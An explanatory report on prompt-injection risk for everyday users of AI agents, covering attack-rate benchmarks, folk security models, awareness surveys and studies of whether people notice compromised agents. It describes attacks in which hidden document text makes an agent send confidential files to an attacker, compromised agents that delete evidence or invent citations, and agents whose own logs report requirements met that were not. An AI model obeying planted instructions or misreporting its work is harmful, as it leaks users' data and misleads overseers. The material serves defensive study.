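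Success rates on comparable tests have been falling. On Gray Swan's benchmark, single attempts succeeded 0.6% of the time against Fable 5, 0.4% against Opus 5 and 0.1% against Fable 5.1, all released within three months. When the Fable 5 generation came out in June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the lowest rate yet seen on a Gray Swan benchmark. In the browser test, the rate without safeguards fell from 6.04% for Fable 5 to 2.64% for Fable 5.1. With auto mode on, only one of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its apps for people on its main paid plans.

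Attackers on the open web show little sign of the skill that testers assume they have. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. About two thirds of the affected pages that they could trace in the Internet Archive had already carried an injection a year earlier. Attackers who reuse the same text and leave it in place for a year are not adapting their methods. For a user who sends an up-to-date agent to ordinary websites and gives it no access to mail or money, a yearly risk below 1 in 100,000 is a reasonable reading of the evidence, and such a user can sensibly dismiss the warning.

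The argument is weaker for anyone whose agent reads incoming mail. Estimating their risk requires knowing how many people are sending injections, which the web studies do not measure. A low number today would reflect the attackers' choices more than the agent's ability to resist them. When few people had agents connected to their mailboxes, thieves gained little by targeting them. As more people connect them, the same email reaches more agents at no extra cost, so attacks can become worthwhile even if a smaller share succeeds. For example, if the success rate falls to a tenth while the number of malicious emails grows twentyfold, the user's risk doubles.

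The average also does not apply to people whom an attacker has a reason to target. A journalist with confidential sources, a company's payroll clerk or a person leaving an abusive partner may face an attacker who will write ten emails, or a hundred. Some of them know that they are likely targets and can refuse the feature for that reason, without estimating *s*. Others, such as a clerk who has never thought of the payroll as something to steal, would assume that their risk is average and underestimate it by several orders of magnitude.

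## How non-experts picture the threat

People deciding whether to switch on an AI agent can weigh only the dangers they can imagine. They rely on a mental model of how computers work and go wrong, pieced together from news stories, earlier trouble with computers and advice from relatives. Most people formed that model before AI agents existed, and it mainly covers viruses, hackers and companies that collect personal data.

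### Eight pictures of viruses and hackers

In *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, Wash (2010) described eight ways non-experts picture security threats, which he called folk models. He interviewed 33 home computer users in the United States about the threats they saw and what they did about them. Four of the models concern viruses, a word the interviewees used for almost any harmful software, and four concern hackers.

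People used their own picture of the threat to decide which expert advice to follow. Some thought of a virus as badly written software that could do harm only after someone had deliberately installed it, so they were careful about downloads but saw little use for antivirus programs. Those who believed that criminals spread viruses to steal information had a reason to scan their computers regularly, since a theft would leave no visible damage. Those who thought hackers targeted only rich and important people saw little point in defending a home computer.

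The table lists all eight models. Wash did his interviews long before AI agents existed, so the last column is an inference about how someone who holds each model would think about using one.

| Model | What people believe | What it suggests about an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses are bad | Viruses do harm, but it is unclear how they arrive or what they do | Nothing definite |
| Viruses are buggy software | A virus does harm only if someone installs and runs it | Reading an email is harmless |
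| Viruses cause mischief | Pranksters write viruses, and people catch them from bad websites and attachments | The agent is safe on reputable sites |
| Viruses support crime | Criminals use viruses to steal information quietly | A theft may go unnoticed, but antivirus software should find the cause |
| Hackers are graffiti artists | Skilled young people break in to show off | Attacks will be a nuisance |
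| Hackers are burglars | Criminals break into any computer that offers an easy chance to steal | Anyone can be a victim, so valuables should be out of reach |
| Hackers hunt big fish | Criminals choose rich or important victims | Ordinary users have little to fear |
| Hackers are contractors | Hackers steal large databases for other criminals | A home user's files are not worth stealing |

The burglar model comes closest to prompt injection. It is right that the attacker wants something valuable and will take it from anyone, and it directs attention to what the agent can reach. It is wrong about the break-in, because the attacker never enters the computer. The agent already has the user's access and sends the data out itself. The graffiti model is also partly right, since more than half of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues studied aimed only to disrupt AI systems. But a user who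 expects pranks will not be watching for the theft of data such as a bank statement.

None of Wash's eight folk models includes software that works as designed but follows an attacker's instructions. A virus scan does not detect a hijacked agent, because the agent is the genuine product and the planted instruction is ordinary text. Wash found a similar gap in how people thought about botnets, networks of hijacked home computers that attackers were using to attack third parties. His interviewees did not imagine that anyone would want their computer for that purpose, so many took no steps to prevent it.

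The belief that danger comes from clicking bad links is especially misleading here. Like the user with the newsletter in the first section, a user in an OpenAI example loses bank statements just by asking an agent to deal with the day's email. A cautious person might even ask an agent to summarise a suspicious attachment instead of opening it, and the agent might then follow the attacker's instructions inside.

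OpenAI tells users that prompt injections trick AIs just as phishing emails trick people. The comparison is meant to replace older pictures of the threat, and it correctly moves attention from harmful programs to deception. However, the habits people have learned for avoiding phishing, such as checking the sender's address, depend on a person seeing the message before anything happens.

How firmly people hold their beliefs about security threats may matter as well as what those beliefs are. In *Too Much Knowledge?*, Wash and Rader (2015) surveyed a large representative sample of American internet users about what causes security problems and how they protected their computers. People with weakly held beliefs about viruses and hackers were the least likely to report taking precautions. The survey can't show that weak beliefs cause inaction, but it gives little reason to expect that a vague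 sense of AI being "risky" will make people careful. The survey also found that beliefs and behavior differed between demographic groups, so a single explanation of the risks is unlikely to suit everyone.

### What AI users do and what worries them

Before browser agents were common, many people were already giving chatbots both content from someone else, which may carry an injection attack, and access to other programs, which such an attack could use. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened a representative sample of 3,270 British adults in June and July 2024 and analysed answers from 906 who used chatbots such as ChatGPT at least weekly. They asked what people shared with the chatbot, whether they had made it themselves, and which other programs the chatbot could access.

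| Behavior | At work (601 people) | In leisure time (763 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared content that someone else had made | 39% | 35% |
| Gave the chatbot access to another program | 24% | 16% |
| Did both | 12% | 8% |

The last row counts people who were open to attack, many of whom may never have been in danger. Someone could have done the two things months apart, and a colleague's spreadsheet is usually harmless. The answers are also self-reported and more than two years old, and chatbots could do much less by themselves then.

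Grosse and Ebert then tested whether factors such as technical confidence, length of experience, and worry about security and privacy predicted who gives a chatbot access to other programs. At work, the only significant predictor was whether the employer allowed chatbots. They found none for leisure time. Employees may take permission as a sign of safety, or employers may connect the programs for them. People who worried about security were not measurably more reluctant to connect a calendar or mailbox, perhaps because they were worried about something else.

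Many users seem to think of the threat as what companies do with personal data. For *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 Chinese users of agents that operate a screen or browser. They asked what data people thought the agents collected, sent, shared and stored, what privacy risks they saw, and how they kept control. Many had no clear idea where their data went, and feared that a company would keep, reuse or sell screenshots. One participant speculated about an outside attacker, but imagined a malicious person who would first gain control of the browser and could then get into an email account and steal its password.

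The interviewers asked about data, so participants naturally talked about data, and the interviews can't show how rarely users think of attackers. The participants also weren't typical consumers. Fourteen were men, 11 had a master's degree or doctorate, and all knew at least one such agent well. Their uncertainty is therefore more informative than their worries, because newcomers are unlikely to know more.

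Opinion polls suggest that concern about data is widespread. EMARKETER's *Data privacy is shoppers' biggest AI shopping fear, by far* cites a January 2026 poll in which 45% of American adults named the collection or use of their data as their top worry about shopping with AI. In Shift Browser's *New Shift AI Consumer Survey Finds AI Adoption Is Surging* (2026), 81% of more than 1,400 respondents were concerned about AI gaining access to personal data or private conversations, and 44% worried about unauthorized actions. Shift sells a browser, so it has a commercial interest in such worries. "Unauthorized actions" comes closest to prompt injection, but it also covers mistakes an AI makes without any attacker. In Japan, JIPDEC's *AI に頼る献立、人に頼る“推し活* (2026), a survey of 1,449 adults, found that unease about AI centred on false information and a lack of rules. Similarly, most of the 21 participants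 in a coding experiment in *Beware EviLLM* (2026) expected errors from AI, but few thought of malicious injections.

These worries are reasonable, but they lead to the wrong precautions. A person who distrusts the company may choose a more reputable brand or opt out of training on their conversations. Neither step prevents a stranger from emailing malicious instructions to the agent.

### How many people know of the attack

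Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and police crime prevention office commissioned a 2026 survey of more than 3,000 people that asked about the attack more directly. According to heise online's *AI fraud*, only 38% thought it realistic that someone could manipulate an AI agent into disclosing personal data. Only a minority knew that invisible instructions in a document can trick an AI that summarises it, though heise online gives no figure.

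The 38% probably overstates how many people would think of the danger when asked to enable a feature. The survey described the scenario and asked respondents to judge it, but the Windows pop-up mentions only "security", so users would have to think of the scenario themselves.

No 2026 survey appears to have asked the public whether they recognise the term "prompt injection" or can explain it, but results for older threats give some idea of what to expect. In *Von Malware bis Passkey* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,005 people by Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, 43% said they knew what phishing was and another 34% had only heard of it. For malware, the shares were 35% and 33%. Phishing has been in the news for two decades, and most people with an email account have received a phishing message, so the share who can explain prompt injection is probably far below 43%.

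Even these figures rely on people's own assessment of what they know, which people tend to overestimate. In a series of experiments, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks, then had them write out an explanation. Most lowered their rating afterwards.

People may overestimate how well they understand the security risks of AI agents. In *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) had ten people without technical training run a guided security check on OpenClaw, an agent that works on the user's own computer. Participants rated themselves on eight aspects of security before and after the check. Seven average ratings rose, including confidence in checking the system and verifying repairs. Only awareness of the risks fell, from 3.8 to 3.6 out of 5, and participants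 explained that they had found gaps in what they thought they knew. With ten people, a fall of 0.2 amounts to two points in total, so their explanation is more informative than the number. Microsoft originally advised users to enable agentic features only "if you understand the security implications". Someone who has never tested their understanding may sincerely believe that they meet that condition.

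### How people judge unfamiliar risks

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge hazards they know little about. Their main findings lead to fairly specific predictions about AI features, but researchers have hardly tested those predictions on agents.

Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) drew on studies in which people rated dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power. Two factors explained most of the differences between hazards. "Dread" is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly, and when its burdens fall unfairly. "Unknown" is high when a hazard is new, invisible and slow to show its effects. Lay people judged risk mostly by dread, while experts' judgements followed the expected number of deaths.

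Prompt injection should score high on the unknown factor and low on dread. It is new and invisible, but it seldom threatens lives, and users choose the feature and can switch it off. Slovic's findings therefore predict that people will regard it as a minor risk even when they know they don't understand it. One email that hijacks thousands of agents at once would be more catastrophic, but few users are likely to know this is possible. No published study appears to have measured how people rate prompt injection on the two factors.

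People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a tendency called availability that Tversky and Kahneman described in 1973. In a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, most people thought tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma did, although asthma killed about 20 times as many. Tornadoes make the news, but a successful injection may go unreported because the victim sees a normal summary and never learns how the documents leaked. People are therefore likely to underestimate the risk until a theft is widely reported, and may overestimate it for a while afterwards.

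The evidence from AI users is indirect. Zhang and colleagues found that public events and other people's bad experiences deepened their participants' distrust of agents, as the availability heuristic predicts, but the distrust was mostly about privacy. Many people also miss news coverage of threats. In JIPDEC's survey, about a quarter of respondents were unaware of reports about ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays a ransom.

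People also tend to be optimistic about their own futures. Weinstein (1980) asked 258 American students to compare their chances of 42 life events with those of their classmates. On average, they considered themselves more likely to own a home and less likely to develop a drinking problem. The bias was stronger for misfortunes that people thought they could control, and for those with a stereotypical victim. Users who believe that cybercrime happens to careless people who click on things see it as both controllable and having a stereotypical victim. They would expect their good habits to protect them from prompt injection, although the attack bypasses those habits.

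Surveys about related risks fit this prediction. In Bitkom's *Cyberkriminalität* (2026), based on interviews with 1,115 people in Germany in 2025, only 37% rated the danger of cybercrime to themselves as high, while 70% saw a wider threat. The gap doesn't prove a bias, since crime can seriously damage a country without affecting most individuals. In the survey that heise online covered, 47% believed they could recognise AI-generated content, yet a third had never used any of the common ways to check it. The closest test with agents comes from *Are You Sure?* (2026), where about 75% of participants felt sure they could spot problems with AI, but 8.6% perceived the risks in the basic experiment.

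The more useful people think something is, the less risky they tend to judge it (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994), although in reality risky activities often bring large benefits. Finucane and colleagues (2000) told participants that a technology, such as nuclear power or food preservatives, had great benefits, but gave no information about its risks. Many participants then rated its risks as lower. In a separate experiment, time pressure strengthened the inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit.

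Users usually see an enabling screen when they already want the feature and are in the middle of doing something else. If the finding carries over, a persuasive description of the time an agent saves will also make the agent seem more secure, even to users who have read the warning. Researchers could easily test this by showing two groups the same warning with different descriptions of the benefit and comparing how likely each group thinks an attack is. No such experiment on an agent's enabling screen appears to have been published.

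### The comparison with cars

People may be able to use an agent sensibly without understanding prompt injection, just as they drive cars, take medicines and fly in aircraft without knowing how these work. If they had to understand such things before deciding whether to use them, they could make very few decisions.

Drivers learn to judge risk partly from feedback. A driver who slides on a wet bend gets a fright and a reason to slow down next time, usually without being injured. Drivers also begin under supervision and have to pass a test. AI agents give their users little feedback of this kind. A user whose agent has leaked documents unnoticed can't tell their experience from that of a user whose agent has leaked nothing. After a year both will feel more confident, but neither will have learned anything about the risk from experience.

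When people get little feedback on their choices, they can rely on others who have better information, as restaurant customers rely on inspectors. Trusting an AI company is reasonable to the extent that someone similarly checks its products and makes the company fix any problems. Users can't confirm this by looking at the screen that asks them to enable a feature.

Simple rules can also replace understanding if they hold in nearly every situation and people can tell when they apply. "Avoid suspicious links" doesn't meet those conditions for agents. "Give the agent access only to what you could bear to lose" comes much closer, because it works whatever the planted text says and however the attacker delivers it. A user can derive it from the burglar model without having heard of prompt injection.

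Some experienced users already think about what limits to set on an agent. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts from early 2026 in which people described using OpenClaw. A language model labelled what mattered to each writer and which part of the agent it concerned. The writers' concerns centred on conditions they set before the agent started work, including what it cost, what it could access and when it had to ask for approval. People who install such software and discuss it on Reddit are more technical than most, but a user can limit what an agent can access without knowing how an attack works.

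The rule is still demanding, because users have to know what is in their folders and accounts and apply the rule each time an agent requests more access. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) examined that decision among software practitioners. The rule is least helpful to people who want an agent mainly to handle their email, because a mailbox often holds the documents its owner would least want to lose.

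## Whether users notice an attack while it happens

In January 2026, Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that reads, edits and creates files for people who don't write software. Its help page advised users to keep financial documents and other sensitive files away from Cowork, to limit it to websites they trusted, and to monitor it for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". The first two are limits that users set before a task starts, but monitoring helps only if they recognise an attack in time to stop it.

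### The objection to the Cowork advice

Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, objected on the day of the launch in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (2026). He did not think it "fair to tell regular non-programmer users" to watch for such actions, though he credited Anthropic with honesty about the risk.

Users can recognise a suspicious action only if they know what a normal one looks like, and Cowork normally works by running commands. For example, Willison first asked Cowork which of his draft blog posts were nearly ready to publish, and it ran a file-search command followed by 44 web searches. Willison worked out from a folder name in the command that Cowork was probably confined to an isolated part of his computer, but someone who can't read commands would have learned only that Cowork was working.

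Two days after Cowork launched, the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on it. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property records, added a document found online, and asked for an analysis. Hidden text in the document instructed Cowork to send one of the records to an attacker's account. Cowork sent the record, which contained financial figures and parts of social security numbers, without asking for approval. Cowork's window showed that a command was running, but to notice the attack, users had to expand that line and understand the details. According to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026), researchers had found the same flaw in Claude Code three months earlier.

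Anthropic has since given users more specific signs to look for, but they would not have helped in PromptArmor's demonstration. Anthropic's page about using Claude in Chrome lists sudden talk of unrelated topics, visits to unexpected websites and requests for sensitive information. The company's *Use Claude Cowork safely* suggests asking whether Claude is opening files or websites the user didn't mention, and whether the task is growing beyond the request. In the demonstration, the stolen file was in the folder the user had asked Claude to analyse, and it went to Anthropic's own service, which Cowork has to contact to work.

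Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, reported that Anthropic first stressed the user's responsibility to monitor Cowork, then confirmed that it would update the software. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the eventual fix, a filter that blocks uploads made with credentials other than the user's. The filter closes this route whether or not the user is watching. In the same article, Anthropic's engineers come close to Willison's position, writing that a non-technical worker "shouldn't be expected to judge" the commands an agent runs.

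The company's advice only partly reflects that view. By November 2026, the Cowork help page said that users "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command" and should look for unexpected patterns instead. But it still told them to monitor Claude for suspicious actions and held them responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf.

Willison assumes in his objection that programmers would do better. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace, quoted by Apostol, similarly says that people with strong technical literacy may be more likely to recognise dangerous patterns. Researchers have since tested how often people notice a compromised agent and whether technical knowledge helps.

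### Nine tasks with a compromised agent

The most direct evidence comes from *Are You Sure?*, a February 2026 study of 303 people. The researchers built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab, with a working mail program, CVs and a collection of computer code. They gave each participant a role, a goal such as choosing the best job candidate, and an agent to help. They had compromised the agent but did not tell participants beforehand. Each participant did three of the nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes.

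| Task | What the compromised agent did |
|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Used the German spelling of "University" |
| Choose a job candidate | Favoured one applicant because of hidden text in a CV |
| Report on a depression questionnaire | Gave a dangerously high score to a patient who was not severely depressed |
| Assess a programmer's code | Misjudged it because of a planted comment |
| Answer a question from the web | Stopped searching and invented its citations |
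| Suggest a software package | Recommended a malicious one with a familiar-looking name |
| Book a medical appointment and a flight | Copied health details into the flight booking |
| Answer email | Sent personal information to an attacker, then deleted the evidence |
| Compare ways to travel | Added $10 to one company's fare |

Most of these are prompt injections, though a few have other causes. For example, the agent revealed the health details because it failed to keep two tasks separate. The damage ranges from an odd spelling to a stolen identity, so an average across the tasks combines very different failures.

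The researchers asked whether participants had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. They counted both "Yes" and "Unsure" as noticing, a generous standard. They then asked participants to describe the problem and separately counted those who identified it correctly.

Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. The first was a notice shown once at the start, much like an enabling screen. The second was a small icon and reminder beside each of the agent's responses. The third was an alert that appeared when the agent produced something suspicious, and it stopped the work until the participant acknowledged it.

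| Warning | All participants who noticed something | Technical professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time notice | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Constant reminder | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Far fewer could say what was wrong, 2.7% with the one-time notice and 17.2% with the interrupting alert. Only 24% of those given the one-time notice were aware of having seen it. One participant said they missed the risk alerts because they were concentrating on solving the problems.

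The alert worked best, but three quarters of the people who saw it still reported nothing unusual. It also appeared when the output was suspicious, which an alert in a real product may not do. A company can time an alert this way only if its software has already detected a likely attack, and then it could also block the action.

### How far the figures can be trusted

The paper gives group sizes of 101, 103 and 99 people in its description of the design, but 183, 60 and 60 in its results. This discrepancy matters little for the main comparison, between the one-time notice and the interrupting alert, because chance would not readily explain that gap with either set of sizes. The gap between the reminder and the alert is much less certain, because with 60 people in each group it is a difference of three people.

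No group worked without a warning, so the study can't show whether a one-time notice is better than nothing. It also has no measure of false alarms, because every task went wrong in some way. Some people might have answered "Unsure" about a good result too, in which case the true rate of noticing was lower than 8.6%.

The 303 participants were far from average. Most used AI tools often or every day, 89.1% had a university degree, 39.3% worked in IT or another technical field, and 70% were under 35. Participants with a master's degree or doctorate noticed problems in 4.6% of cases, compared with 10.7% for those with less education, which gives some reason to doubt that less experienced people would do worse. The laboratory setting could bias the result in either direction. Outside a laboratory, people may look harder because their own money and documents are at stake, but they may also pay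 less attention after hundreds of uneventful tasks.

The researchers wanted every participant to face an attack, so they chose GPT-4o, which had followed the attacks 98.9% of the time in advance tests. Current agents resist most attacks. The study therefore measures how often people notice a compromised agent, not how often agents become compromised.

We can combine the two kinds of evidence by multiplying the chance of a successful attack by the share that users fail to stop. In the earlier example of ten targeted emails, the yearly risk was 5.8% at the lower success rate. It would fall to 5.3% if the user caught and stopped 8.6% of the successful attacks, and to 4.4% if the user stopped 25%. Even these small reductions are optimistic, because the researchers waited until the agent had acted to ask whether users had noticed the attack, and by then the personal information in the email task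 had already been sent.

### Confidence, expertise and ease of checking

Before the tasks began, about three quarters of the participants said they often checked AI output. Neither this habit nor their confidence that they could spot problems predicted who would notice an attack. The detection rate was 8.0% among the more confident participants and 8.9% among the less confident. Some of the checking was shallow. One participant looked only for simple errors in the form of the code and trusted the AI with the logic. Another checked the first few results and, when they were right, trusted the rest.

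People who had seen AI go wrong before were more likely to notice an attack (9.5% against 5.0%). Among those who found the agent's output inconsistent with what they expected, 24.3% noticed, compared with 6.9% of everyone else. The researchers treat this as evidence that an active, questioning attitude protects people. But a person who spots an invented citation will naturally rate the output as inconsistent, so noticing the attack may have led to the low rating.

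In the study, technical professionals noticed attacks less often than other participants under all three warnings. When the compromised agent recommended a malicious software package, none of them noticed anything, compared with 8.1% of the others. The researchers call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that specialists judge the quality of the agent's work but assume it is honest.

The study found no clear advantage for professionals, but its numbers are too small to show that expertise does harm. Under the one-time notice, the difference between roughly 5 of 69 professionals and 11 of 114 other participants could easily be chance. Cunningham may still be right that technical people are safer overall, because they know how to isolate an agent and which connections to avoid. That protection comes from setting the agent up well and doesn't depend on watching it.

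How easily people could check the result made a larger difference. With the interrupting alert, the share of participants who noticed something rose from 6.3% to 40% in the cover letter task and from 9.8% to 50% in the web search task. An odd spelling is visible at a glance, and a citation takes a minute to look up. The share rose only from 7.9% to 15% in the travel task and from 9.3% to 15% in the email task. Participants who wanted to check a fare had to work it out again from another source, and those handling email had to find out what the agent had sent even though it had deleted the message.

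Knowing that a task was dangerous did not help participants notice the problem either. They rated the problem in the medical task as the most serious of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, but only 7.3% had noticed it.

As an unwelcome side effect of the warnings, participants who saw the reminder or the alert but still missed the attack often said afterwards that they trusted AI more. One of them, an IT professional, said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Feeling safer is reasonable if alerts are a sign that the product protects its user, but dangerous if the user then stops checking or gives the agent access to more accounts.

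### How well people catch an agent's ordinary mistakes

Two other 2026 studies examined how people supervise agents that make mistakes even when no one is attacking them. They are useful because the participants knew that checking was part of the job, so they had a better chance of noticing errors than users who are thinking only about their task.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers a coding agent and six short Python tasks each. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it failed an automated test, and a comment explained the fault. In the other two it contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the tests but broke a written requirement. The researchers told participants in advance that the tests covered only basic functions. They also recorded eye movements with smart glasses, and heart rate and breathing with a watch.

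In the first round, participants found and fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks. The researchers then showed them how their solutions had performed, and in the second round they succeeded in 18 of 35. This suggests that feedback helps, although the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. When participants missed a defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, and seeing their earlier failures barely lowered that confidence.

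Programming skill did help in this study. Success rose from 16.7% among the six beginners to 57.1% among the seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference. The results may differ from HAT-Lab's because people were looking for different things. A programmer who has to vouch for code will search it for bugs, but may not think to check whether someone has tampered with the agent's advice.

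A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came straight after a failed test, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. But if one uneventful task is enough to relax someone's attention, a warning shown when they install an agent will do little months later.

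Neither eye movements nor heart rate and breathing reliably distinguished the defects that participants caught from those they missed, which is discouraging for anyone hoping that a computer could detect when its user has stopped paying attention. Time was a much better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, and the successful ones spent more of that time without typing, probably reading and thinking. Careful supervision therefore uses some of the time the agent is supposed to save. In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user said they scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background.

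*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of what people can learn from an agent's own record of its work. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology firm and used Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft agent that lists its steps and keeps screenshots.

In the first study, participants supervised the agent as it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart in the browser contained only two.

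In the second study, the researchers tried to design a better record by testing three kinds of summary to help participants judge finished answers. A flowchart of the agent's steps worked worst, with participants rejecting 39% of the wrong answers. A list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions worked best, with participants rejecting 65%. The summaries covered different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

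For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new display and compared it with the original. Participants who spotted an error did so about 40 seconds sooner with the new display. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the original, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but they were more confident in those mistakes with the new one, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

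A likely reason is that the display relied on the agent's own reports. If the agent logged that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick, even if it had not. The problem is worse in an injection attack, because the attacker may influence what the agent reports.

These participants missed a large share of the errors, even though they had only one piece of work in front of them, knew it might be wrong and had time to examine it. Someone using an agent to clear their inbox has none of these advantages. An attack might sometimes be easier to spot than a subtle bug, for instance if the agent opened a banking site, but an attacker can choose a method that avoids obvious signs.

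### When the screen shows nothing wrong

Paying closer attention would help users only if the attack were visible. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the planted text was too small and pale to read, and The Decoder called it "virtually invisible to human eyes". Users could have read every visible word of the document without finding the attack.

The agent's actions may look just as ordinary, because sending a file is suspicious only if the user didn't want it sent. Anthropic's engineers say that someone who investigates later faces the same problem. After a planted instruction has led an agent to give data away, the log contains only "a successful, authorized API call", a normal request from one program to another. The company therefore concludes that it has to inspect incoming material before the agent acts on it.

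People can miss an attack even when they enter the prompt themselves. In a security exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it. The prompt looked like a list of routine steps, but one step was to send secret login details to an outside address. The colleague ran it, and when the company repeated the test 25 times, Claude sent the details in 24. The colleague could have read the whole prompt, while most victims of a planted instruction never see that much.

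More capable agents may be harder to follow. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than beginners do, so some people evidently learn to spot an agent going off course. But Anthropic's engineers expect spotting such errors to become harder as models write more ambitious commands, and harder still when users run several agents at once.

Users also have very little time to react. Anthropic warns on the Cowork help page that Claude could act on a planted instruction "before you notice". Stopping the agent then may protect the remaining files, but the attacker will still have any file already sent. Cowork can also run scheduled tasks while the user's computer is off, when nobody may be watching. Anthropic advises users to keep sensitive files out of these tasks and to review the results after each run, although a successful attack may leave nothing unusual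 in the results.

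## What happens when permission is asked again and again

Permission prompts spare users from watching the agent all the time, because the agent waits for an answer before it acts. But the prompts help only if users judge each request correctly, the hundredth as carefully as the first.

Developers usually require permission for whole types of action, so an agent that must ask before running any command will ask before listing the files in a folder as well as before deleting them. Nearly all of these requests are harmless, so users who read every prompt find that reading rarely changes their answer. They gradually learn to recognise the box and click to approve. Psychologists call this loss of attention to a repeated message habituation. If an attacker later takes over the agent, the dangerous request appears in the same box with the same buttons, and only a few words may differ.

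### Habituation in brain scans and on phones

Researchers at Brigham Young University have used brain scans to measure habituation to security warnings. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people who saw the same warnings repeatedly. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling after that, according to the abstract, which Schneier (2015) reprinted in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*. In an earlier experiment, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2014) found that activity also fell for pictures of ordinary software, though less sharply than for warnings. They attributed the fall to the way the brain works, not to laziness or carelessness.

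In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) ran two longer experiments to test whether attention recovers overnight and whether people who look less also behave less safely, which a single session in a scanner can't show. In the first, 15 people spent about half an hour in a scanner on five consecutive days and saw 260 images a day, most of them security warnings. An eye tracker counted the points on each warning where their gaze rested. The average fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered between days, but not enough to make up for the decline.

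For the second experiment, the researchers built an app store and asked 102 students to use it on their own phones for three weeks. Each weekday the students had to download and rank three apps. Before each download, a notice listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students never to accept four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos, and used a quiz to check that everyone knew them. Students saw an average of 4.7 notices a day, and more than a third included a forbidden permission.

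Students refused 87% of the risky apps at the start and 64% after three weeks. By then, students whose notice always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose notice kept changing its appearance refused 76%. The students still cared about the four permissions, rating their concern at 6 out of 7 on average in a final survey.

Vance and colleagues acknowledge that the students may also have relaxed because no risky app ever harmed them. But the students who saw the changing notice weren't harmed either, and they went on refusing much more often, so seeing the same notice repeatedly probably accounts for a good part of the decline.

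Working with AI agents encourages habituation even more. The students saw fewer than five notices a day and had a good reason to refuse every third one. A programmer with a coding agent may see dozens of prompts a day and go for weeks without a dangerous one. Vance and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment with a similar task. After people had clicked through a rapid series of identical messages, only 14% immediately noticed when the text changed.

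The habit may form before someone has even used an agent. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which habituation to harmless notifications carried over to security warnings. This can happen even when people know which is which. By the time an agent shows its first prompt, users have already dismissed thousands of cookie notices and update reminders.

### What Claude Code users approve

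For most of its history, Claude Code asked users for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published earlier in 2026, reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts and blamed "approval fatigue". By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. It gave no reason for the rise, which could reflect less attentive users, better-behaved agents or a different way of counting.

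When Claude describes how it intends to do a task and asks for approval, users reject 39% of these plans, a much higher share than for permission prompts. Plans appear less often than prompts, which may keep people attentive, but they are also easier to judge because they describe the work in ordinary sentences and users know what they want built. A safe plan can still be wrong for the project, so users have more reasons to reject it. The gap shows that Claude Code users do refuse things they dislike, but it doesn't measure how much less carefully they read prompts.

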